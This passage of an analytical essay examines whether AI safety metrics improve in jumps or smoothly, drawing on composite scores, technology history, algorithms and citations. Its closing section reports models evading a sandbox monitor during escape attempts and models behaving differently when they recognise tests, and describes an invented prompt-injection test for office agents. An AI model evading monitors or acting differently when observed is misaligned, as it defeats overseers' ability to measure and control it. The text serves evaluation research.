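Averaging also doesn't hide an idea that improves many subproblems at once. Suppose a tenth of the jumps on each subproblem come from general ideas that help all 100 at once. The spread of four years' progress then rises from 5% to 17%, and adding more subproblems could not bring it below 16%. Each general idea lowers the average by 5 points in one step, a quarter of the progress expected in four years. The chance of at least one such idea in that time is 33%.

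A composite score can therefore show a jump when an idea helps with most subproblems, but it hides the jump from an idea that solves only one. Richard Ngo's examples of compelling insights, relativity and natural selection, were very general. If the composite score of the best available system stays smooth for many years, that is some evidence against frequent insights of this kind in alignment, but much weaker evidence against narrower ones. An idea that becomes useful only gradually as models grow might also produce no visible jump.

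Counting subproblems can be misleading too. If one subproblem has half the weight and 99 others share the rest, the spread is 25%, the same as for four equal subproblems. Even when the weights are equal, a few hard subproblems can come to dominate a safety score as researchers solve the easy ones, making it rougher, as happened with total cost in the simulations by McNerney and colleagues. If 95 of 100 attack success rates are already near zero, further progress depends on the other five and has a spread of 22%.

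### Scores that are not plain averages

An attacker can choose where to attack, so a company may care more about its worst result than its average. It may also use a geometric mean, which multiplies N results together and takes the Nth root. The same event can look very different depending on the formula. The table shows three events for a score based on ten error rates.

| Event | Plain average | Geometric mean | Worst part |
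|---|---|---|---|
| All ten start at 40%, and one falls to 0.4% | 40% → 36% | 40% → 25% | 40% → 40% |
| All ten fall from 40% to 30% | 40% → 30% | 40% → 30% | 40% → 30% |
| Nine are already at 4%, and the tenth falls from 40% to 4% | 7.6% → 4% | 5% → 4% | 40% → 4% |

The breakthrough in the top row produces a large step in the geometric mean and none in the worst-part score. In the bottom row, researchers only bring the last subproblem up to the standard of the others, but anyone who sees only the worst-part score would think they had made a huge advance. All three formulas agree only when every part improves together.

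A worst-part score doesn't become smoother as the number of subproblems grows. In the example with 100 subproblems, each has a 1.8% chance of getting no jumps in four years, so there is an 84% chance that at least one gets none. If all 100 start at the same level, the average will have fallen by about 20 points by then, but the worst-part score probably won't have moved. It stays flat until every subproblem has had its first jump, which takes 5.2 years on average, and then falls by a full 5 points. In practice, researchers would probably concentrate on the worst subproblem, which would shorten the wait.

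### Jumps in the history of technology

If averaging hides jumps in practice, narrow measures of technology should have more jumps than broad ones. We can roughly test this with AI Impacts' study of past technologies, some results of which appeared in Chapter 2.

According to AI Impacts' account of the method, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress from social media, a public bounty and their own searches. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Using the measure described in Chapter 2, they counted any result at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend as a substantial discontinuity, and one at least a hundred years ahead as a large discontinuity. They also called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real surprise.

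They found 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of the large ones were also robust. Those 14 came from ten events, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. In an average trend, large, robust discontinuities made up only 1.4% of new data points but provided 14% of the progress.

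The researchers also sorted the trends by type. A feature is one desirable characteristic, such as ship size. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, is closer to the purpose of the whole activity.

| Type of metric | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 |
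| Single technical feature, such as particle energy | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Overall performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other types | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were more common in product features than in overall performance, as averaging predicts, since performance usually depends on several features. If both were equally prone to jumps, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about 5% of the time for jumps of ten years, and 0.6% of the time for jumps of a hundred years.

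Single inventions sometimes follow the same pattern. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, but the researchers found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness. The 1858 telegraph cable put the speed of short messages across the Atlantic about 2,000 years ahead, but according to a later post from AI Impacts, it took a whole day to send a few sentences and failed completely after three weeks. A broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of data multiplied by the distance it travels, had no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

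The sample is still small, with only six performance measures, and the 16 product features are not independent. They include several measures of building height, and the same pyramids cause jumps in all of them. Even if the 16 features amounted to only eight independent trends, five of them with a large jump, chance would produce such a gap between features and performance measures about 3% of the time. But that calculation can't correct for bias from deliberately searching for trends with jumps, since people may find jumps in single features easier to remember and suggest.

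The trends also cover very different periods. The data on building heights go back thousands of years, so they had many more opportunities to include a jump than the image recognition data, which cover only 2010 to 2012. The number of jumps also depends on the curve used to extend the past trend. Two trends in the size of British warships contain 17 jumps between them if the researchers use a line or an exponential, but none if they use a curve that accelerates faster than an exponential.

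Uneven effort, rather than averaging, may be the main reason for the difference. According to the later AI Impacts post, many records for ships and buildings came about because somebody wanted to build something large and could pay for it, not because methods or materials had changed. Few people work steadily to maximise the size of a ship, but many want ships that carry goods cheaply, so overall performance may attract more regular effort and improve more smoothly. A narrow safety metric could likewise jump because a company ignored it for years and then decided to fix it.

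### Large steps in algorithms

Computer science provides a larger sample that nobody selected for its jumps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms that textbooks treat as important. Each family solves one problem exactly, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem, n. For example, when n is a million, an algorithm that needs n × log₂(n) steps is about 50,000 times faster than one that needs n² steps.

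Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one didn't. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, while computer hardware improved smoothly over the same decades.

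Some of those improvements came close together, much like the bursts that Yin and Wang found. In 1971, Donald Knuth showed how to build optimal binary search trees, which are used to look up data, in a number of steps proportional to n³ instead of an exponential number. Hu and Tucker reduced it to n × log(n) the same year, and nobody has found a better exact method since.

The division between tiny and enormous gains is even sharper when a program may return a slightly wrong answer. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared the best approximate algorithm with the best exact one for each of 118 problems, mostly the same ones. Between 85% and 90% had no noticeable speed-up, several had average gains of more than 1,000% a year, and very few were in between.

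One of the extreme cases is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. Solving it exactly for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

Progress was very uneven on individual problems but much steadier across the field as a whole. In every decade since the 1970s, approximation led to improvements on about 8 to 12% of the problems. If each of the 118 problems had an independent 10% chance of improving in a decade, the share would usually be between 7% and 13%. Averaging alone would therefore make the field about this steady.

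But averaging doesn't hide a slowdown. For exact algorithms, Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and smaller shares in later decades. They suggest that some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit, that the easy discoveries may have run out, or that researchers may have turned to approximation.

With gains this unequal, the formula for a composite score can matter more than the data. Suppose that, of 100 problems, 52 have no speed-up, 34 have a tenfold speed-up and 14 have a billionfold speed-up. The median problem hasn't improved. The geometric mean speed-up is 40-fold, and the plain average is 140-million-fold, almost entirely because of the 14 extreme cases.

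Both studies exaggerate the contrast between small and large gains because they ignore constant factors. A new algorithm that is three times as fast on problems of every size counts as no improvement. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants where they could and found that including them rarely changed the size of the recorded gains. This makes the large gains more credible, but the small ones are still left out. About half the problems have an exact algorithm that nobody can improve in the sense the studies use, so a flat line may mean that no further improvement of this kind is possible. Neither study counts how many people tried and failed, so neither can show whether the large gains took rare ability or many attempts.

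### Publish the parts

Anyone who publishes a composite safety score should also publish the separate results. Suppose an average of ten error rates falls by 4 points. One rate may have fallen by 40 points while the other nine stayed the same, which would suggest a narrow idea or a targeted fix. All ten may have fallen by 4, which would suggest a general cause, such as a better base model or an idea that helps everywhere. Or five may have fallen by 16 while the other five rose by 8, in which case the company has traded some kinds of safety for others.

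An average can hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour, as it does in the experiments by Chen and colleagues in Chapter 3. The AARs closed 59% of the safety headroom on average across ten kinds of misbehaviour. The results for social bias and privacy were close to that average, but the AARs closed 26% of the headroom for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking.

Separate results are useful only if the tester runs enough tests on each part. In Chapter 1's example, 500 attacks per model gave a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between two releases. If the tester divides those attacks equally among ten categories, the standard error for each category is about 10 points, so a 15-point fall in one category could easily be chance. With 100 categories, about two will seem to have improved by more than two standard errors even if nothing has changed.

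The publisher also needs to give the formula and weights, and say when it adds or removes a category. If nine categories have error rates of 10% and a tenth has 60%, dropping the tenth lowers the average from 15% to 10% without making any model safer.

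## Can many small insights pass for volume?

Insights can look like steady work if they are small and frequent enough. The jump process in Chapter 2 produces visible steps only because its jumps are large and rare. Suppose an attack success rate falls by 10 points a year on average, through improvements that arrive at random times. If an average of r improvements arrive each year and each is worth s points, the standard deviation of a year's progress is s√r. That is 7.1 points for two 5-point improvements a year, but only 0.7 points for 200 improvements of 0.05 points each.

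Testing also adds noise. With about 600 attacks per test, each result has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two annual tests has a standard error of about 2.8 points, even if the research progresses smoothly.

| Improvements per year | Size of each | Spread of a year's true progress | Spread of a year's measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 7.1 | 7.6 |
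| 20 | 0.5 points | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.05 points | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Perfectly smooth | – | 0 | 2.8 |

The bottom two rows are almost the same. Even an analyst who knew the exact size of the measurement noise would need more than 2,000 years of annual tests to tell them apart. More precise tests are not a practical solution either, because reducing the standard error to 0.05 points, the size of one improvement, would take nearly a million attacks per test.

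The line also looks the same whoever made the improvements. Suppose 20 exceptional researchers at one company each find ten improvements a year, while their 2,000 colleagues find none. At another company, 2,000 ordinary researchers each find one every ten years. Both companies make 200 improvements a year. Hiring another 2,000 ordinary researchers could double the slope at the second company, but it wouldn't change the slope at the first.

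The first company doesn't fit the genius-insight model exactly, because its insights are small. But someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment takes a rare ability could expect a curve like this one, with no steps. A smooth curve is therefore evidence about how large the contributions were, but not about how much talent they required.

### Are most advances small?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls progress "lumpy" when a few large advances provide most of it. In a 2016 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that big lumps are rare and that most innovation comes from detailed practice, not targeted research.

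Hanson was writing about AI capabilities. He and Yudkowsky had argued for years about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought this would require unusually lumpy progress, because one team would have to find an advance large enough to put it far ahead of every other team.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that if you plot the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, the curve isn't perfectly smooth, but its biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He added that a big idea usually needs many small matching insights before it works, which spreads out its effect. AI Impacts' own study of past technologies mostly fits this view, since large, clear jumps provided 14% of progress on average.

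The financial returns that Scherer and Harhoff studied fit the idea of many small insights less well, because a small share of innovations earned a large part of the total. But such data probably miss many of the minor improvements people make during ordinary work, where Hanson thinks most innovation happens.

The two sides also disagree partly about what "lumpy" means. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the term, raises the question of how uneven a distribution has to be to count. If the largest tenth of contributions provide 46% of progress, as in Chapter 2's example, Hanson could say that most progress comes from the other nine tenths, and Yudkowsky could say that nearly half comes from just one tenth.

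Small advances may also depend on large ones. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It counted a noun as a new idea once at least ten papers had used it in each of two successive years. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, and declined after each rise. A new noun isn't always a new idea, but the pattern suggests that big ideas create opportunities for small ones. If so, a count that treats ideas as independent understates the contribution of the big ones.

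### One large advance

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that it was evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had discarded everything human players had learned over centuries, and the program played better as a result. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple design. Only two years earlier, no program had come close to beating a professional.

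Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, and that the same goes for advances in AI. He said two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Whether he is right depends on how many earlier advances the estimate is based on. For a Pareto distribution, the standard estimate is

exponent = number of advances / sum of ln(size / smallest size)

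If 100 earlier advances give an estimated exponent of 1.5, and the next advance is 100 times as large as the smallest, the estimate falls only to 1.42. If the true exponent is 1.5, a series of this length has about a 10% chance of containing at least one advance that large, but only a 0.5% chance of containing two. This supports both parts of Hanson's reply.

With only ten earlier advances, however, the same event lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 0.98, where the largest jump makes up a substantial share of all progress. Alignment is a young field with few advances that everyone considers important, so a single large one could reasonably change people's expectations a lot.

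Hanson's second lump may also have appeared. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple general design with a lot of compute beat many specialised algorithms. But the advantage of that design, the transformer, grows with compute, so part of the models' success came from spending more money. In the 2019 interview, Hanson agreed that AlphaGo, the program's predecessor, was "a lump", but he thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

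Even a very large jump wouldn't show that the work took genius. Yudkowsky suggested that if other laboratories couldn't quickly copy AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, or both.

### Can citations measure the size of an advance?

Hanson proposed using citations, rather than individual cases, to test whether machine learning progresses in larger lumps than other fields. If it does, its citations should be spread more unequally across papers, because larger advances attract more of them. He quoted a 2018 article in *Science* which reported that most disciplines have the same citation curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected recent machine learning to follow much the same curve.

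The passage he quoted also gives a reason to doubt the test, because it describes a model in which papers with many citations attract more just because they already have many. If researchers in every field cite this way, the curves could look alike even where the real advances differ greatly in size.

Hanson later pointed out another loophole himself. Suppose the four best papers in one field are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, while those in another are worth 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. If a paper's citations depend only on its rank, both fields will have the same citation curve. He thought this unlikely and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

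More recent data show citations becoming more unequal. Lu and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for citations in computer science, where 0 means every cited paper gets the same number and values near 1 mean a few papers get almost all of them. The coefficient stayed at about 0.60 until 2017, then climbed to a peak of 0.69. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, as the *Science* article found, these values imply that the top tenth of papers went from receiving about 46% of citations to 56%.

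That is what one would expect if progress had become lumpier, but it is only weak evidence against Hanson. The figures cover all of computer science, mix papers of different ages, and lack a comparison to other fields. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to researchers crowding into one area. They recorded 918,862 moves between subfields, and 54% were into AI.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares citations across fields. The top fifth of AI papers received about 80% of the citations, and in every field examined, citations were more unequal among AI papers than among other papers. But the AI papers apply AI to other sciences, so they are a poor guide to progress in machine learning itself.

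Citations are also very uneven within a single career. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, looked at 15 Nobel laureates and found that the top tenth of their articles received 71% of the citations. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's 2019 remark that the most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, although people who win prizes for their best work may have unusually uneven records. It also means that an exceptional scientist produces both large and small contributions, so the size of a contribution is a poor guide to the talent behind it.

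### How much do average scientists contribute?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. The rival view, that top research builds mainly on other top research, is called the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

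Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's idea by studying citations in physics. They concluded in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) that later discoveries build on the work of a relatively small number of physicists. Even minor papers relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on about 868,000 papers from 2003, grouped into life, health, physical and social sciences. In all four groups, the most-cited 1% of papers referred to earlier top-1% papers more often than less-cited papers did. The difference was smaller in the physical sciences, which included computer science, than in the life and health sciences.

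Authors might simply cite whatever is already famous, so Bornmann and colleagues repeated the test using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for the citing authors to know how popular they would become. The results hardly changed. But this check doesn't rule out the effect of fashionable topics. If many people work on a topic, its papers will cite one another and all collect more citations.

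Citations also miss some of the work that Ortega had in mind. Bornmann and colleagues note that experimental science depends on technical support, which reference lists don't capture. They also found that a notable share of the references in top papers were to medium-impact work, and they don't know whether the top research would have been possible without it. An engineer who keeps a safety test running could likewise be essential to a discovery and never be cited.

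Even a perfect record of who discovered what wouldn't show how much talent mattered, because luck also concentrates success. If 100 equally talented researchers make 200 discoveries at random, the luckiest ten will make about 24% of them. Now suppose that success brings money and staff, so that each researcher's chance of making the next discovery is proportional to one plus the number they have already made. The top ten will then make about 38%.

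AARs offer a way to measure the effect of luck. A company could give the same task to 100 copies of one agent, all with the same ability, and count how many discoveries each one makes. If discoveries were much more concentrated among human researchers than among the copies, luck alone would not explain the difference, although unequal resources still might.

### Does adding researchers produce more insights?

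A field in which few people make most of the contributions can still benefit from hiring, because a larger intake may include more of those few. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested this using US academic physics between 1963 and 1975. The number of new assistant professors rose sharply in the early 1960s and later fell sharply, but the share who published something that received at least one citation in their first three years stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute is proportional to the number who enter the field, whereas the historian of science Derek Price had argued that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total.

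Because hiring rose and fell, this is a useful test of effort, and the result supports the volume-driven model. But one citation in three years is a low threshold, and the study counts how many people contributed, not how much each contributed. It is therefore better evidence about small insights than about large ones.

It also may not apply to AARs. Hiring 1,000 more people probably brings in some exceptional ones, but 1,000 more copies of an AAR all have the same ability. The extra copies could add a great deal if the next improvement only requires luck, but they will add nothing if it requires an ability the AAR lacks. So far, AARs have done about as well without human ideas as with them, which suggests that they can find at least some small improvements by themselves.

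Small insights make the effect of effort easier to see on a chart. In the example of 200 improvements a year, if doubling the staff doubles the number of improvements, the attack success rate falls by 20 points a year instead of 10, and the difference is clear after one year. With two 5-point jumps a year, chance could hide the difference, as in Chapter 2's example. If improvements get harder to find, the change in slope will be smaller in both cases.

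A disappointing result might reflect duplicated work rather than a lack of talent among the new staff. Lu and colleagues argue that a large community that converges on one approach explores less than its size suggests.

A good result is ambiguous too, because a few exceptional people may be directing everyone else's work. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, humans chose the AARs' starting directions. A company could test this by adding ordinary researchers or AARs while holding constant the number of senior researchers and the time they spend on supervision. If the slope keeps rising, ordinary labour was the main constraint. If it soon stops rising, the constraint may be senior researchers' attention, or the added researchers may be duplicating one another's work.

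### Would someone else have found it?

If several people make the same discovery independently, it didn't depend on one particular mind. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are looking at the problem. He noted that many people had independently discovered this idea too. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he treated multiple discoveries as normal and wrote that the ones made only once need a special explanation.

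Merton could cite a 1922 list of about 150 multiple discoveries, but the list doesn't show how common they are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the innovation researcher Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, where teams register each protein structure before they publish it, 2.9% of proteins involved more than one independent discovery. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that other researchers reached the result first on about 2.5% of projects.

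If each year there is a 2 to 3% chance that someone else publishes an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Clancy thinks the yearly chance is probably higher for important ideas. If it is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%.

Major inventions are duplicated far more often. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. It found that 105 involved more than one apparently independent effort, and that in 72 cases more than one effort succeeded or nearly succeeded.

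Big ideas therefore seem to depend less on particular people than small ones do. One would expect the opposite if big ideas needed the rarest minds, but the difference could arise because more people are looking for big ideas. Suppose anyone working on a problem has a 2.5% chance of solving it in a given year. With one other person working on it, the chance of a duplicate that year is 2.5%. With 50 others, it is 72%, although the problem is no easier. Competition varies about this much in Clancy's data on proteins, where the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

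A small safety improvement that only one team finds is not a sign of genius unless many others were looking for it. Nor does a discovery made by two teams independently show that ordinary researchers could have made it. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so it didn't require Newton, but an ordinary mathematician might still have been unable to invent it.

Duplicates among copies of one AAR are even weaker evidence, because the copies have the same training and tend to try the same things. A better test would be to give the problem to a less capable model from another developer. That model would have to work offline and have been trained before the discovery became public, or it might just repeat what it had read.

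Periods of isolation provide a natural version of this test. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart. Clancy quotes Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, who was stuck on a problem for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. Even a large and able community can evidently miss useful results for decades, perhaps because its members are working on other things.

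AI companies that keep their safety research secret create similar conditions. Suppose two companies each find 200 small improvements without sharing them, and later learn that they have 50 in common. Each company would then have found a quarter of the other's improvements. If the shared improvements came from many different employees at both companies, that would be evidence that finding them doesn't require rare minds. If the same few people at each company found nearly all of them, the genius-insight model would look more plausible, even though both companies' curves were smooth.

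## How can a jump or a slope in a real metric be tested?

A jump on a safety chart may come from the metric's formula, a change in the test, luck, a new idea or extra work. Analysts can check these explanations one at a time, as an invented example shows.

A company releases a new version of its AI agent every four months. A tester gives each version 500 office tasks of ten steps. Half of the steps involve a document in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and the other half involve a password that the agent has no permission to use. A task counts as safe only if the agent completes all ten steps without following any hidden instructions or using any of the passwords.

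| Release | Month | Safe steps | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 85% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 84% | 17% |
| 4 | 12 | 89% | 31% |
| 5 | 16 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 20 | 97.5% | 78% |
| 7 | 24 | 97.2% | 75% |
| 8 | 28 | 98.2% | 83% |

The share of safe tasks rises by an average of 6 points per release up to release 5, then by 43 points in a single release.

### Does the scale create the jump?

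A ten-step task behaves like the ten-part safeguard in Chapter 3. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, the share of safe tasks is the share of safe steps raised to the tenth power, so steady improvement on steps can produce a sudden rise in safe tasks. Suppose the odds of resisting a temptation at each step started at one to one and doubled with every release. The first eight releases would complete 0.1%, 2%, 11%, 31%, 55%, 74%, 86% and 93% of tasks safely. The safe-task rate would rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, although the agent improved at the same pace throughout.

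The log-odds scale removes this distortion. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 wherever the score starts. On the ordinary scale, a small gain in log-odds changes the score in proportion to p(1 − p), as *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives for AI agents that work for longer and longer. The same improvement therefore looks about five times smaller at 95% than at 50%.

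In the example, the log-odds of a safe step rise by 0.20 per release up to release 5 and then by 1.47, so the jump also appears on the log-odds scale. The slowdown after the jump mostly disappears on that scale. The share of safe tasks rises by only about 3 points per release after the jump, half the earlier pace, but the odds of a safe step still grow by 18% per release, compared with 22% before. Someone looking for the plateau that the genius-insight model predicts could easily mistake the slowdown in safe tasks for one.

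Log-odds magnify noise near 0% and 100%. If one attack in 500 succeeds against one release and two in 500 succeed against the next, the log-odds change by 0.69, although the difference is almost certainly luck. Harder tests are a better solution. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets aside every question that the three strongest reference models all answer correctly and measures ability on the rest. Testers can also choose a measure with no ceiling, such as the time experts need to break a model's safeguards. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

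The tenth-power formula also depends on the steps being independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that language models make nearly all their errors at a few key points. If one difficult step in ten caused all the failures and the agent got it right 90% of the time, it would complete 90% of tasks safely, rather than the 35% the formula gives for 90% success at every step. Scoring the steps separately is more reliable than inferring their success rates from the task score.

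### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have already argued at length about jumps of this kind. In the early 2020s, they noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, and called them emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

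Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden jumps in ability to the metric. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so accuracy on an answer with L digits is roughly the per-digit accuracy raised to the power L. They gave arithmetic problems to four models of the GPT-3 family, and when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the jumps became smooth improvement. When they asked more questions, the small models that had seemed to have no ability did better than chance.

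They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two of the 39 metrics in use, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored one model family with a metric that gives credit for assigning a higher probability to the right answer, its jumps disappeared. They also made image-processing networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a sharp enough metric.

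Later work found jumps that better metrics don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted test scores against models' error in predicting their training text. Scores on two exam-style benchmarks stayed flat until that error fell below a threshold and then rose, even on two continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues also object to the digit-counting metric, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They point out that one of Schaeffer's smooth-looking charts uses a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest, so the choice of scale can hide a jump as well as create one.

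*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation. In its experiments, the same small models were trained many times with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting values. The runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, even on a continuous metric. As Berti and colleagues summarise it, the chance that a run succeeds rises smoothly with model size. A company that trains each release once could therefore get a large step from a lucky run. If safety training behaves the same way, repeating the run with other seeds would show whether the step was luck.

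The all-or-nothing score may still be the right one to publish. If an agent leaks a customer's password at step nine of ten, the customer is harmed even if the other steps are safe. A rise in the score from 35% to 90% of tasks is therefore a real gain in safety, but it isn't evidence of a breakthrough. To count as such evidence, a jump should appear under several reasonable metrics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds that the jump should also appear with different subsets of the test and different prompts, and that researchers should look for a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

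### Did the yardstick move?

**Graders.** Before testing release 6, the company also replaced its grader, the AI model that labels each step safe or unsafe. The old grader labelled a step unsafe even if the agent only copied a hidden instruction into its notes. The new one labels a step unsafe only if the agent acts on the instruction. When the tester runs the old grader on the stored transcripts of release 6, it labels 96% of steps safe, compared with 97.5% for the new grader. The rise in log-odds shrinks from 1.47 to 0.98, so the change of grader produced a third of the jump.

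Real graders can cause much larger errors. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran automated attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The first version of the paper counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. The second, from November 2026, also requires the grader to label the response harmful. The old rule had overstated success two- to threefold, and six- to sixteenfold for attacks that Mitra developed against one generation and replayed on another. A developer who made the same switch between releases could therefore halve its measured attack success rate without changing the model.

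The order of the four generations stayed the same under both rules, so comparisons within one rule were fairly robust. But the harm label is not very reliable. A larger model checked 52 responses and agreed with the original grader about refusals 96% of the time, but confirmed only 34 of 46 harmful labels.

**Attacks.** Mitra also found that attacks developed against one generation rarely produced harmful answers from another, whether older or newer. A test made of attacks that beat release 5 could therefore make release 6 look much safer, even if new attacks would beat release 6 just as easily. Replacing the old attacks with new ones can make safety appear to drop suddenly. To compare releases most fairly, a tester would search for new attacks against each one with the same budget and also run a fixed set of attacks on all of them.

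Even when the set of test tasks stays fixed, the meaning of a score can change from one era of models to the next. *CurveShift* (2026) tests whether the relationship between a task's difficulty and an agent's chance of success has the same shape across eras. If newer models gain mostly on hard tasks, the size of the improvement depends on how many hard tasks the test contains.

Some metrics count the incidents that a monitoring system catches, so they improve if agents get better at evading it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

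In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. A chart of alarms could show improvement while undetected escapes became more common.

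**Test recognition.** Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Suppose the agent in the example resists 99% of temptations when it recognises a test and 87% when it doesn't. It then scores 90% if it recognises a quarter of the tests and 96% if it recognises three quarters. Better recognition alone could explain the rest of the jump, with no change in how the agent behaves at work.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares figures from Anthropic's audits. The model's recognition that it was being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much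 this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in real use of the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often guessed what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was testing whether they could resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for a trick.

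Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI considers the test useful for comparing models. But the gap varied by 27 points among the six models, more than enough to create a step between two releases. The best check is to compare the test results with records of ordinary use. In the example, suppose the tester finds the same improvement there, from 90% to 96%.

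A flat line needs the same scrutiny as a jump or a slope. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score probably means that safety has got worse.

### Is the jump bigger than chance?

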